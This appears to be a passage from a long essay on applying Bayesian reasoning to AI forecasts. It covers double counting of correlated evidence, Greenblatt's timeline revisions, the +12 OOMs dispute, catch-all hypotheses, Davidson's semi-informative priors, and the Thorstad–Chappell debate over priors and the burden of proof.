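Suppose that each of five such papers, taken alone, favours the rival by 3:1. Multiplying the ratios gives 243:1, or nearly eight bits. A reader who began at 10:1 in favour of the surprised model would end at about 1:24. But suppose that once the first technique has worked, each later success has a probability of 0.98 under the rival and 0.96 under the surprised model. The last four papers then contribute a factor of only 1.09 between them. The total is about 3.3:1, and the reader still favours the surprised model by 3:1. (These numbers are illustrative, as are the other likelihoods below.)

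A failure of one of the later techniques would have been more informative. With the same numbers, it would have moved the odds by a factor of two back towards the model that gave the earlier success a lower probability. A later success can also be informative when a model specifically implies that activation engineering will fail where RLHF succeeds.

People seldom write their ratios down, so most double counting probably happens in memory. According to the essay, someone who remembers several gut judgements that all pointed the same way can feel that she has seen overwhelming evidence, when she has made one judgement several times. Multiplying the ratios is a useful check, because if the product is enormous but no single observation seemed revealing, the numbers are probably wrong.

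### Benchmarks that rise together

Benchmark scores tend to rise together because a larger training run or a better training method can raise them all. Suppose ten scores jump in one year, and the first jump has a probability of 0.6 if AI progress is speeding up and 0.3 if it is steady. Treating the ten jumps as independent, each with these same probabilities, multiplies the odds that progress is speeding up by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. But if each of the other nine jumps, given the jumps before it, had a probability of 0.95 if progress is speeding up and 0.9 if it is steady, the correct factor is about 3.3.

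In the essay's medical example, a sick patient whose first rapid COVID-19 test was a false negative is likely to get another from the same kind of test, so a different kind is more useful. The equivalent for AI is a measure that could easily have moved differently from the rest. One such measure is the reliability of AI agents, which Narayanan's team found rose much more slowly than accuracy.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found another. He uses METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's own tasks. He had expected it to be about four times longer. On the easily checked tasks, a system can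 write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes, so one bad decision rarely ruins the work. He thinks systems' judgement on less clear-cut matters is improving much more slowly.

That gap is more informative than ten scores rising in step, because he couldn't have predicted its size from the general rate of progress. It also shows why averaging all the scores would be a mistake. Most AI research requires expensive experiments or good judgement, so success on software tasks that are easy to check is limited evidence that AI systems can automate it.

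### How much one release should count

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought there was about a 25% chance that AI systems would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), written in August, he cut this to about 15%, reducing the odds by a factor of 1.9. He had thought the year might bring a time horizon of eight hours. Instead, the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days. That was faster than the 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically, but possibly only because of a single jump when OpenAI released o3.

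A reader of Redwood Research asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, or to avoid alarming the public, while it developed better systems. Greenblatt replied there that most of his update came from the year as a whole, and that GPT-5 had merely prompted him to write it up. Before the release, another reader had quoted a statement that OpenAI's system with gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad would stay unreleased for many months. GPT-5 was therefore a poor guide to what the company could already do.

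Plausible alternative explanations for an observation reduce its likelihood ratio. Suppose that when a release is the best a company can do, the probability that it disappoints is 0.9 if progress is slowing and 0.2 if it isn't. If the company held back for commercial reasons, the probability is 0.5 either way. Someone sure that GPT-5 was OpenAI's best would multiply their odds of a slowdown by 4.5 after a disappointing release. Someone who thought there was only a 40% chance that it was OpenAI's best would multiply them by 1.7. A hundred disappointed reviews of GPT-5 wouldn't add much, since they all describe the same product.

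By March 2026 Greenblatt had completely reversed the cut he made in August. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten his expectations. He writes that this "isn't that much of an update by itself", because some releases will always be large jumps. But Opus 4.6 then beat his expectations too, even after he had seen the other two. His other reasons included the software tasks and a planned increase in computing power. His probability of full automation by the end of 2028 rose to perhaps 26%, doubling the odds.

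Two jumps in AI progress can be stronger evidence together than the first one suggests. If progress is steady, a jump usually brings forward later gains, so a lull should follow. Suppose the first jump has a probability of 0.5 if progress is accelerating and 0.4 if it is steady, and a second jump soon afterwards has a probability of 0.5 if progress is accelerating and 0.25 if it is steady. The first jump then favours acceleration by a factor of 1.25 and the second by a factor of two, for a combined factor of 2.5.

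Greenblatt's estimate went from 25% to 15% and back to 26% in little more than a year. One reversal doesn't prove that he overreacted in August, since new evidence can point the other way, but it is a reason to treat any single year's evidence with caution. He describes his guesses as unstable. He explicitly avoids one kind of double counting. More useful AI systems speed up AI research, but his forecast already assumed that progress would accelerate as automation came closer, so once he had concluded that automation was closer, he could not shorten his timeline again for the acceleration.

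In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a different reaction to GPT-5. They report that interest in their earlier essay surged after the release, apparently among readers whom GPT-5 had disappointed. They find this strange, and ask how good people's evidence can have been if an update to one product changes their view of where AI is going. They also don't regard GPT-5 as a failure. Its automatic switching greatly increased the use of "thinking" systems, which they see as a sign that companies are concentrating on useful products, as their view would suggest.

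Narayanan and Kapoor are right that their thesis allows for either a disappointing or an impressive GPT-5, but how far a reader should move also depends on the rival model, which may not fit both outcomes equally well. If a disappointing GPT-5 had a probability of 0.5 under the normal-technology model and 0.3 under *AI 2027*, which needs rapid progress, the release favours normal technology by a factor of 1.7. On the same numbers, a more impressive release would have favoured *AI 2027* by a factor of 1.4. It was therefore reasonable to move slightly towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but not to change worldview.

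### When an observation rules something out

Progress in 2025 was also evidence against the idea that AI had stopped improving soon after GPT-4. Greenblatt thought there was a reasonable case for raising his probability of full automation by 2033 on this basis, but the absence of very fast progress outweighed it, and he lowered that probability from 50% to 45%. If the evidence had ruled out a stall altogether, he would have had to decide which remaining possibilities should receive its probability.

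Bayes' rule answers this in a simple way when the observation was equally likely under every survivor. If an observation E eliminates a possibility K, each surviving possibility S grows in the same proportion:

P(S | E) = P(S) / [1 − P(K)]

With three possibilities at 50%, 30% and 20%, eliminating the last one leaves 62.5% and 37.5%. The first two keep their odds of 5:3.

The proportions change when one remaining possibility made the observation more likely than another did. A participant in the dispute below illustrates this with a game. Someone tosses two fair coins and scores 1 if the first lands heads. If the first lands tails, the score is 2 when the second lands heads and 3 when it lands tails. The scores therefore have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. A player then sees that the second coin landed heads. This rules out a score of 3 and makes scores of 1 and 2 equally likely, because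 the two tosses are independent. Scaling up the original probabilities of 1 and 2 would wrongly give 67% and 33%, because it ignores that she was certain to see heads if the score was 2 but had only an even chance if the score was 1.

If a truthful friend had checked whether the score was 3 and told her only that it wasn't, 67% and 33% would have been correct. Both observations rule out a score of 3, but they lead to different probabilities.

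### The dispute over twelve orders of magnitude

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagined that computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016. An OOM (order of magnitude) is a factor of ten, and compute is the amount of calculation used to train a system. AI companies could then have used 10<sup>35</sup> operations on a project instead of 10<sup>23</sup>. He described five things they might build, including a game-playing network as large as a human brain and a simulation of evolution, and thought it 90% likely that something transformative would follow within five years.

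The number matters because of Cotra's framework. She estimated how much compute it would take to build transformative AI with the ideas of 2020, then projected how quickly compute would grow and ideas would improve. Her median was about 12 more orders of magnitude, which gives Kokotajlo's scenario a 50% chance. In the discussion of *review of fun with 12 ooms of compute*, he calculates that a reader who raises this to 80% but otherwise keeps the shape of Cotra's distribution should expect transformative AI in the late 2030s.

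One reviewer objected that the evidence concerned the wrong amount of compute. He argued that showing how to make something with a trillion dollars is no reason to think it can be made with a million. Nobody was going to have 12 more orders of magnitude of compute soon, so he saw no reason to shorten timelines.

Kokotajlo answered that this isn't how updating works. He compared it to guessing how much steel a bridge will need, starting from a range of 10<sup>2</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> tons. Someone learns that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, and so excludes everything above 10<sup>5</sup>. She shouldn't pile all the lost probability just below the limit. She should spread it over the whole remaining range, and so become more confident that 100 or 1,000 tons will do. (A limit of 10<sup>5</sup> would exclude the longest bridge itself, but a limit of 10<sup>6</sup> serves his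 argument equally well.)

Another participant replied with an example. Suppose a particular approach has a 20% chance of working, and if it works, 5 or fewer further orders of magnitude are enough. If it doesn't work, 5 or fewer will almost certainly not be enough. Suppose we also put 30% credence on needing 13 or more. We then learn that a different approach will very probably work with 12 at most. This removes most of the 30%, but it isn't evidence about the first approach, so our credence in "5 or fewer" should stay almost exactly at 20%. He thought that raising it to about 26% "would not make any sense".

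The 26% needs a small correction. Excluding the whole 30% and scaling up the rest gives 20 / 70, or 28.6%. He gave the second approach a 95% chance of working, so up to 5% might remain on 13 or more, and scaling would then give at least 27.1%. The figure of 26% would be right if 10% remained, as in an example Kokotajlo had just used. Taking the exclusion as complete makes the two answers easiest to compare:

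| Further orders of magnitude needed | Credence before | After, if the news was equally likely in both surviving ranges | After, if the news is independent of the first approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 20% | 28.6% | 20% |
| 6 to 12 | 50% | 71.4% | 80% |
| 13 or more | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Both answers follow from Bayes' rule. In the last column, the news was 1.6 times as likely if 6 to 12 orders of magnitude are needed as if 5 or fewer are. That ratio is reasonable in the example, because the second approach working is often the reason no more than 12 are needed. Kokotajlo objected that eliminating an alternative always provides evidence for what remains. The coin game shows that this is wrong as a general rule. He also made a better argument, that his scenarios supported only the claim "12 is probably enough", so they shouldn't count against the low range in particular.

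He even thought the low range should gain more than its proportional share. An argument that 12 orders of magnitude are enough is nearly as strong for 11 and only a little weaker for 10, so it also casts some doubt on the upper part of the surviving range. If the argument had a 0.9 probability of seeming convincing when 5 or fewer orders of magnitude are needed, and 0.7 when 6 to 12 are, credence in the low range would rise from 20% to 34%.

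His critic later accepted a smaller increase. He said that perhaps 80% of his credence in the low range came from surprising combinations of techniques, which Kokotajlo's scenarios didn't address, and 20% from straightforward scaling, which they did. If the 20% in the example is split the same way, 16 percentage points stay the same and the other 4 grow to about 6, for a total of about 22%.

Kokotajlo also argued from the shape of the resulting distribution. A person who puts 80% on 12 or fewer but only 20% on 6 or fewer has put 60% on the six steps between. She must think 11 is much more likely than 13, and he doubted that anyone knows enough about AI to distinguish them so sharply. The reviewer did see a reason for a steep drop, which was that if a trillion times more compute weren't enough, something fundamental would probably be missing, and another tenfold increase would hardly help.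 Eliminating the top range can't resolve this part of the dispute, because it concerns which distribution was reasonable to begin with.

The right update depends on where the 20% came from. If a reader's credence in 5 or fewer comes from a rough curve drawn over many orders of magnitude, she has no reason to think the news favours one surviving range over another, and about 29% is a good default. If it comes from a specific idea whose success has nothing to do with the news, she should stay near 20%. Kokotajlo was arguing with both kinds of people, so no single update was right for all his readers.

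### The models nobody has thought of

Both calculations assume that the list of possibilities is complete. The ranges of compute cover every possibility, because any number of orders of magnitude falls into one of them, but the models of transformative AI do not, since Yudkowsky, Christiano, the *AI 2027* forecasters and the normal-technology camp could all be wrong. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony gave the name "catch-all" to the hypothesis that none of the theories under consideration is true.

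The catch-all is hard to use because it has no clear likelihood. The probability of an observation under it is an average over all the theories that nobody has stated, weighted by how plausible each would be:

P(E | catch-all) = Σ P(T | catch-all) × P(E | T)

Nobody can list all the theories T, let alone work out what they imply. The essay on updating allows comparing a single hypothesis with "I don't know", but recommends having at least one concrete explanation and ideally two.

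Omitting the catch-all doesn't affect the odds between the named models, but it inflates the probability of every one of them. Suppose three models have priors of 30%, 20% and 10%, which leaves 40% for the catch-all. Without it they become 50%, 33% and 17%. The error can grow when something happens that none of them expected:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the surprise | Posterior with the catch-all | Posterior without it |
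|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 0.05 | 25% | 75% |
| Model B | 20% | 0.02 | 7% | 20% |
| Model C | 10% | 0.01 | 2% | 5% |
| Catch-all | 40% | 0.10 | 67% | omitted |

A reader who omits the catch-all, the possibility that none of the named models is right, goes from 50% to 75% on Model A after an observation to which Model A gave only a 5% chance, because the other two models gave it even lower chances. A reader who includes the catch-all becomes slightly less confident in Model A, but her answer depends on her guess that the observation had a 0.10 probability under the catch-all. If she had guessed 0.02, Model A would have ended at 54%. The philosopher Wesley Salmon therefore recommended in 1990 that scientists compare named theories only with each other. This works for choosing between Models A and B, but anyone who needs to know how likely Model A is still has to guess and should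 try more than one value.

Some readers who turned to Narayanan and Kapoor after GPT-5 may have made this mistake by considering only two models. If *AI 2027* loses credence, some of it should go to other models and some to the catch-all. Kokotajlo left room for a catch-all in 2021. He reasoned that his scenario had a 99% chance of producing transformative AI, but lowered this to 90%, partly to allow for unknown unknowns. After talking to people who disagreed, he listed ways the scenario could fail. One was that larger networks might stop improving as predictably as they had.

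The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly had good reason to reserve credence for theories they hadn't thought of. Choosing the best available theory is a safe way to find the truth only if the true theory is among those available. But in fundamental science, researchers have often failed to conceive of theories that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, thought that all parts of the body shed particles that collect in the reproductive cells. On Stanford's account, he never conceived of the alternative that parents and children resemble each other because both develop from a shared line of hereditary material. Similarly, the astronomers searching for Vulcan could not have included general relativity among the explanations they considered.

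Only a small number of people have worked out models of transformative AI, mostly within the past twenty years. This makes a common reply to Stanford, that far more people are looking for alternatives in modern science than there were in Darwin's time, less convincing here, though it may be true of physics. The people modelling transformative AI have already missed at least one important possibility. Yudkowsky has admitted that in 2008 he overlooked how far AI might progress just by using thousands of specialised chips.

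Stanford's cases are theories of hidden causes, but the problem affects broad forecasts less. "Strong AGI will arrive by the end of 2035" is either true or false, whatever the right theory is. If someone puts 60% on the named models, and her average probability for that forecast under them is 30%, they contribute 18 percentage points to her overall probability. The catch-all holds the other 40%. If she thinks the chance under it could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, her overall probability lies between 22% and 38%. Stanford's argument is a reason to keep the catch-all large, but not to prefer either end of that range, because a theory nobody has thought of could imply faster change than in *AI 2027* or slower change than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

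## Starting probabilities and the burden of proof

Before seeing the evidence, a reader chooses how much probability to give each named model and how much to reserve for theories nobody has thought of, say 40%. These choices will hardly matter if plenty of strong evidence comes in, but they may decide what she ends up believing if little does.

Suppose one reader gives a model a 50% chance of being right and another gives it 1%. Both then see an observation that is ten times as likely if the model is right as if it is wrong. They agree on how much weight to give it and later observations of the same strength.

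| Independent 10:1 observations | Reader who began at 50% | Reader who began at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 2 | 99% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 91% |

The first observation widens the gap between the readers from 49 points to 82, although neither has made a mistake. After three such observations, the gap is under nine points. Evidence about transformative AI is usually much weaker than this. In the earlier example, the slow improvement in the reliability of AI agents multiplied the odds by 1.5. The second reader would need 12 independent observations of that strength to pass even odds, so the basis for her initial 1% matters a great deal.

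### Counting years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, looked for a reasonable starting probability for AGI based on as little information about AI as possible. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky then co-led. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Since then she has heard only how much effort researchers have put in and that they haven't yet built AGI.

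He begins with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Each year of research counts as a trial, and the chance of success is the same every year but unknown. Laplace treated every possible chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first trial. After n failures, the next trial then has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. With 64 failures by 2020, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

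Davidson thinks this is too high, because the same rule implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. If each month counts as a trial instead of each year, the 91% becomes 99%.

He therefore replaces Laplace's 50% with a lower first-trial probability, f, based on how long comparable projects have taken. He also has to decide how quickly failures should lower it. He usually assumes one "virtual success", which means that the reader starts as if she had already seen one success in 1/f trials. For f = 1/300, this is one success and 299 failures. The 64 real failures bring the total to 364 trials, still with only one success:

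P(success next year | n failures) = 1 / (n + 1/f) = 1 / (64 + 300) = 1/364, or about 0.27%

To get the probability of AGI by 2036, he multiplies together the chances of failure in each of the next 16 years. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

P(no AGI by 2036) = 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, or about 95.8%

This leaves a 4.2% chance of success. Someone in 1956 who assumed one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have put the chance of AGI at 25% within 100 years and 50% within 299 years.

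The number of virtual successes reflects how sure the reader was about f. Someone who starts at 1/100 and sees 100 failures should drop to 1/200 if she assumed one virtual success, but only to 1/110 if she assumed ten. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and the choice within that range makes little difference here, since half a virtual success would give 3.6% by 2036 instead of 4.2%.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

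Davidson bases f on four reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble AGI development in some respect. The last column shows the result of his formula for each value of f, taking 1956 as the start of research.

| Reference class | Value of f | How informative Davidson finds it | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | most informative | above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% |
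| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | weakly informative | below 8.9%, or below 4.2% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative | below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative | 6.4% |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because people remember successful fields better than failed ones, his cautious estimate is well below what this list alone would suggest. The conjectures provide the best data but are the least similar to AGI. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks someone else could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His preferred range for f is 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% probability of AGI by 2036.

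Experience since 1956 does little to narrow Davidson's range of 1/100 to 1/1,000. Suppose a reader begins with equal credence in 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. After 64 years without AGI, each counted as a failure, her credences are about 7%, 36% and 56%. The failures count strongly against 1/10, but they are only about 1.5 times as likely under 1/1,000 as under 1/100, which amounts to about 0.6 bits of evidence.

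This weakens the common argument that AGI must be far away because decades of attempts have failed. With f = 1/1,000, those decades lower the annual chance only from 1/1,000 to 1/1,064. Under Davidson's method, someone who in 2020 gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 would have had to expect, before anyone tried, that it would probably take a thousand years or more.

The start date matters less than it seems to. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research, f = 1/300 gives a probability of only 0.22% by 2036. When Davidson weights each year by technological progress, the probability is about 3%.

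The definition of a trial matters more. Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a system. Both were growing fast, so many trials would fall between 2020 and 2036. His central estimate rises from 4% to 8% when he counts researcher-years and to 15% when he counts computing power. For his central overall estimate, he gives the three definitions equal initial weight and reserves 10% for AGI being impossible. For his low estimate, he uses f = 1/1,000, gives no weight to computing power and reserves 20% for impossibility. For his high estimate, he uses f = 1/100 and puts most of the weight on researchers and computing power. Karnofsky reports the figures for 2060.

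| AGI by the end of | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| 2060 | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

A first-trial probability (f) of 1/300 leads to a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) mistakenly gives that 4% as Davidson's best guess for f. If f were 4%, AGI would be about 15% likely by 2036.

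A LessWrong reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because AI research has no clear-cut first trial and nobody can sensibly give one a probability. That describes the research fairly, but Davidson doesn't need the trials to be real. His formula spreads probability over the total effort AGI might take, and he can choose f, the probability of success on the first trial, by asking how likely success seemed within 50 or 100 years. If he changes the length of a trial from a year to a month, he can lower f so that those answers stay the same. The objection does show that f is a judgement about difficulty and can't be measured by looking at the first year.

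### What the method leaves out

Davidson deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. A year in which they win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad counts the same as a year without progress, because both end without AGI. He calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would drop from 8% to 4.6%. AGI didn't arrive, so the estimate fell even though AI progressed rapidly over those five years. In the version that counts calendar years, nearly all of the drop occurs because fewer years remain before 2036. Five more years without AGI lower the annual chance only from 1/364 to 1/369.

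This makes the method a poor forecast, but Davidson intended it as a starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks the progress of those five years was five times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. She should then move from 4.6% to about 19%. If she used the version that treats growth in computing power as extra trials, she has to leave that growth out of the factor of five, because she has already counted it.

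Davidson would also like someone to collect the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and check how well the method would have predicted them. Without such a test, the figures summarise his judgements about reference classes and have no track record.

### Is this century special?

Karnofsky used Davidson's figures to answer a broader doubt, that claims about transformative AI are too wild. He suggests that people who react this way are usually comparing these claims to something like a founder's claim that her start-up will be the next Google. She may have good arguments, but almost none of the enormous number of start-ups become Google, so her arguments have to overcome a low prior.

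He applies this to his own claim that this century has a 15–30% chance of being the most important. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky thinks it might, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Getting from 1 in 10 million to 15% takes about 21 bits of evidence.

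But he doesn't think people should treat this century as randomly chosen:

- If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive now are among the very first, and early generations may have unusual influence.
- Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and for most of the time before that there were few people and very little cumulative technological progress.
- The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all of earlier history, and growth at the current rate can't last more than about another 80 centuries.
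- Less than a century has passed since the first programmable electronic computer.

Karnofsky thinks it is reasonable to give humanity a 10% chance of launching a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries. That averages about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century. He admits that his claim requires a probability about 100 times higher, so he still needs an argument for it.

Moving from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 is a change of about 13 bits, and much of it comes from the guess about a galaxy-wide civilisation rather than from observation. The economic facts are better evidence that centuries differ, but they show only that the present era is unusual, and that era could last a long time. If a decisive change must end today's growth within 80 centuries, and is equally likely to come in any of them, the chance that it comes in this one is 1.25%.

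The narrower claim that AI will soon be able to automate science needs much less evidence. In 2021 Karnofsky gave this about a 50% chance by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. Starting from Davidson's 13% and 20%, he needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 6.7 and 8 respectively, or about three bits in each case. He then gives at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events, and at least another 50% that whatever replaced them could build a lasting galactic civilisation. Multiplying two-thirds by 50% twice gives about 17%, near the bottom of his range. Davidson's priors are a starting point only for the two-thirds, not for either 50%.

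Karnofsky also considers the complaint that experts have repeatedly predicted human-level AI and always been wrong. In his account, such predictions peaked between 1956 and 1973, and few experts after that expected human-level AI in the medium term. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. If he is right, a reader who lowers her credence for every past wave of excitement is treating some waves as failed predictions of human-level AI when they were mainly about something else.

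### Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, defends a low prior for the stronger claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth in intelligence that would have to follow. Davidson's estimates for AGI therefore do not count against his argument.

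That growth would be very unusual. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to increase a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad points out that rapid growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

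Thorstad concludes that the hypothesis is extraordinary, meaning it has a low prior probability, and so requires extraordinary evidence. He thinks a few suggestive considerations aren't enough, and that people should give the hypothesis low credence until its supporters produce much better reasons.

Put this way, his principle follows from Bayes' rule, but the evidence doesn't have to look extraordinary. Suppose a lottery draws one of 10,000 numbers, and a newspaper prints the right number 99% of the time and otherwise prints a wrong one, with each wrong number equally likely. Someone who sees her number in the paper should go from 0.01% to 99% confidence that she has won. An ordinary line of print provides almost 20 bits of evidence, because the paper would hardly ever print her number if it hadn't won.

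People can draw a convincing growth curve whether or not the growth will continue, as they did with population, so Thorstad is right that extrapolating such curves gives the hypothesis weak support. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is closer to the evidence he asks for. But it covers only about a year, and the hypothesis requires acceleration to continue while intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude.

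Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. Drug companies obtained more than 40 approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, but chips kept improving at the same rate because companies put far more people and money into the work. Thorstad thinks no industry can keep this up. Supporters of the hypothesis expect AI systems to serve as the extra researchers, so the chip example makes their view less likely only if those systems can't multiply fast enough to make up for the falling productivity.

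A reader can use these cases to set her prior or to update it, but not both. If she gave the hypothesis a 1% probability because growth usually levels off, she can't lower that probability again when she reads that population growth slowed.

### The dispute over small probabilities

Thorstad extends this reasoning in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. Many longtermists, who think improving the distant future should be a priority, rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is implausible before anyone looks at the evidence, and that its supporters haven't offered enough evidence to change this, so credence in it should stay low.

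He complains that supporters often contest neither point. They say that the hypothesis surely deserves some modest probability, perhaps 1%, and that this is enough because so much is at stake. A 1% chance of a benefit a million times larger than usual is worth 10,000 times the usual benefit on average. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" and makes three main objections:

1. Anyone can invent high-stakes possibilities. Perhaps everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. The way to dismiss this is to argue that it's implausible, and nobody should give it 1% just because it would be terrible.
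2. Detailed claims about the distant future compete with countless others, and they can't all be true. Most must therefore have tiny probabilities. The versions of the time of perils that imply the greatest benefits combine four claims: extinction risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will stay low for a million years or longer.
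3. The move becomes expensive with repetition. If an argument depends on a dozen independent claims and each has a 1% chance, the chance that all are true is 10<sup>−24</sup>.

The philosopher Richard Chappell, whom Thorstad had quoted as an example, replied in the discussion of the Reflective Altruism post. He thinks reasonable people can disagree about what is implausible before seeing the evidence. He finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions extremely implausible, including what he takes to be Thorstad's belief that people could not possibly settle other star systems within the next two thousand years. He argues that neither side may treat its own prior as justified by default and demand that the other side argue against it. In his view, anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to offer reasons, whether or not they are the sceptic.

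Chappell had also objected to Thorstad's earlier description of the arguments for the time of perils as "inconclusive". An inconclusive argument can leave a claim unlikely without making its probability negligible. People insure their houses against fire even though a fire is unlikely. When the stakes are very high, anyone who dismisses a claim has to show that its probability is negligible.

Chappell is right about "inconclusive", and Thorstad is right that 1% isn't a minimum that every serious-sounding claim deserves. How small the probability is depends on judgements neither of them can settle by a rule. If each of the four claims in the time of perils has a 50% chance given the ones before it, their combined probability is about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 0.01%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

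Thorstad's second objection is also stronger against detailed scenarios than against broad claims. The exact sequence of events in *AI 2027* has thousands of alternatives, so its prior must be very low. The claim that strong AGI will arrive by the end of 2035 covers many possible sequences, so its prior can be much higher.

Some priors are better than others, even when people disagree about which to use. People can criticise a prior by working out what else it implies, as Davidson did when he rejected Laplace's rule for implying a 91% chance of AGI by 1966. He also checked whether the same method would predict too many other breakthroughs. If researchers began work on ten transformative technologies, each with a first-trial probability of 1/20, the formula would predict between three and four successes in the first decade. People who disagree about AI can still agree that this is far more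 than history suggests.

### A rule of debate is not a probability

People often use "burden of proof" to mean either a rule about who has to argue and what happens if they fail, or a low prior probability. Thorstad has a low prior in mind when he defines an extraordinary claim, while Chappell is objecting to the rule.

A regulator may refuse to let a company sell a drug until trials show that it works, because approving a useless drug can do great harm and the company is best placed to run the trials. This rule does not mean that an untested drug has no chance of working. Similarly, a government could require AI companies to prove that a system is safe, or require critics to prove that it is dangerous, but neither rule would change the probability that the system is dangerous.

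Confusing a starting probability with the burden of proof can lead to errors in both directions. Suppose a reader gives a catastrophe a 1% prior, and the people predicting it then fail to make their case. They have lost the debate, but her credence should stay near 1% unless their failure is itself evidence. If she drops it to zero, she treats a rule of debate as evidence. She would make the opposite mistake if she raised it to 10% because sceptics "haven't ruled it out".

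The wording of a question can also seem to shift the burden of proof, because "AGI will arrive by 2100" sounds bolder than "AGI won't arrive by 2100." Someone who starts from Davidson's 20% needs evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of about 25 to become 99% sure that AGI won't arrive by then, but only a factor of four to become 50% sure that it will.

### Whether there is a correct number

Some people think the search for a prior is misguided. In one online exchange about AI risk, a writer argued that unprecedented catastrophes of this kind have no canonical probability, meaning no single number that the evidence obliges everyone to accept. His critic replied that intelligent aliens who see a moon-sized meteor heading for their planet can surely work out that they are likely to die, even if no meteor has ever hit it. The critic added that strong evidence about AI is common too. The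 everyday world is full of information about algorithms, economics and politics, and people who argue about AI catastrophe constantly appeal to it. He thought an ideal reasoner could learn enough from this information to make her starting probability irrelevant.

The writer agreed about the meteor, because the aliens know the physics. He replied that with AI, people disagree about the mechanism. If one model predicts disaster and another predicts safety, and both predict everything seen so far equally well, neither more data of the same kind nor unlimited computing power will change any reader's relative confidence in the two models. Other observations may move supporters of the two models in opposite directions, so even a long series of them may not lead the two sides to agree.

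The writer's argument is valid for models that predict the same observations, but the main models of transformative AI differ slightly in their predictions. The Olympiad medal, METR's measurements and the reliability of agents each favour some model by a small factor. The critic is right that such differences exist and that people could find more, but he describes what an ideal reasoner could do. Actual forecasters have so far extracted only a few bits of evidence. They also disagree about the likelihoods, as Carla and Dan did over good behaviour, and more evidence reliably makes people's views converge only if they interpret it similarly.

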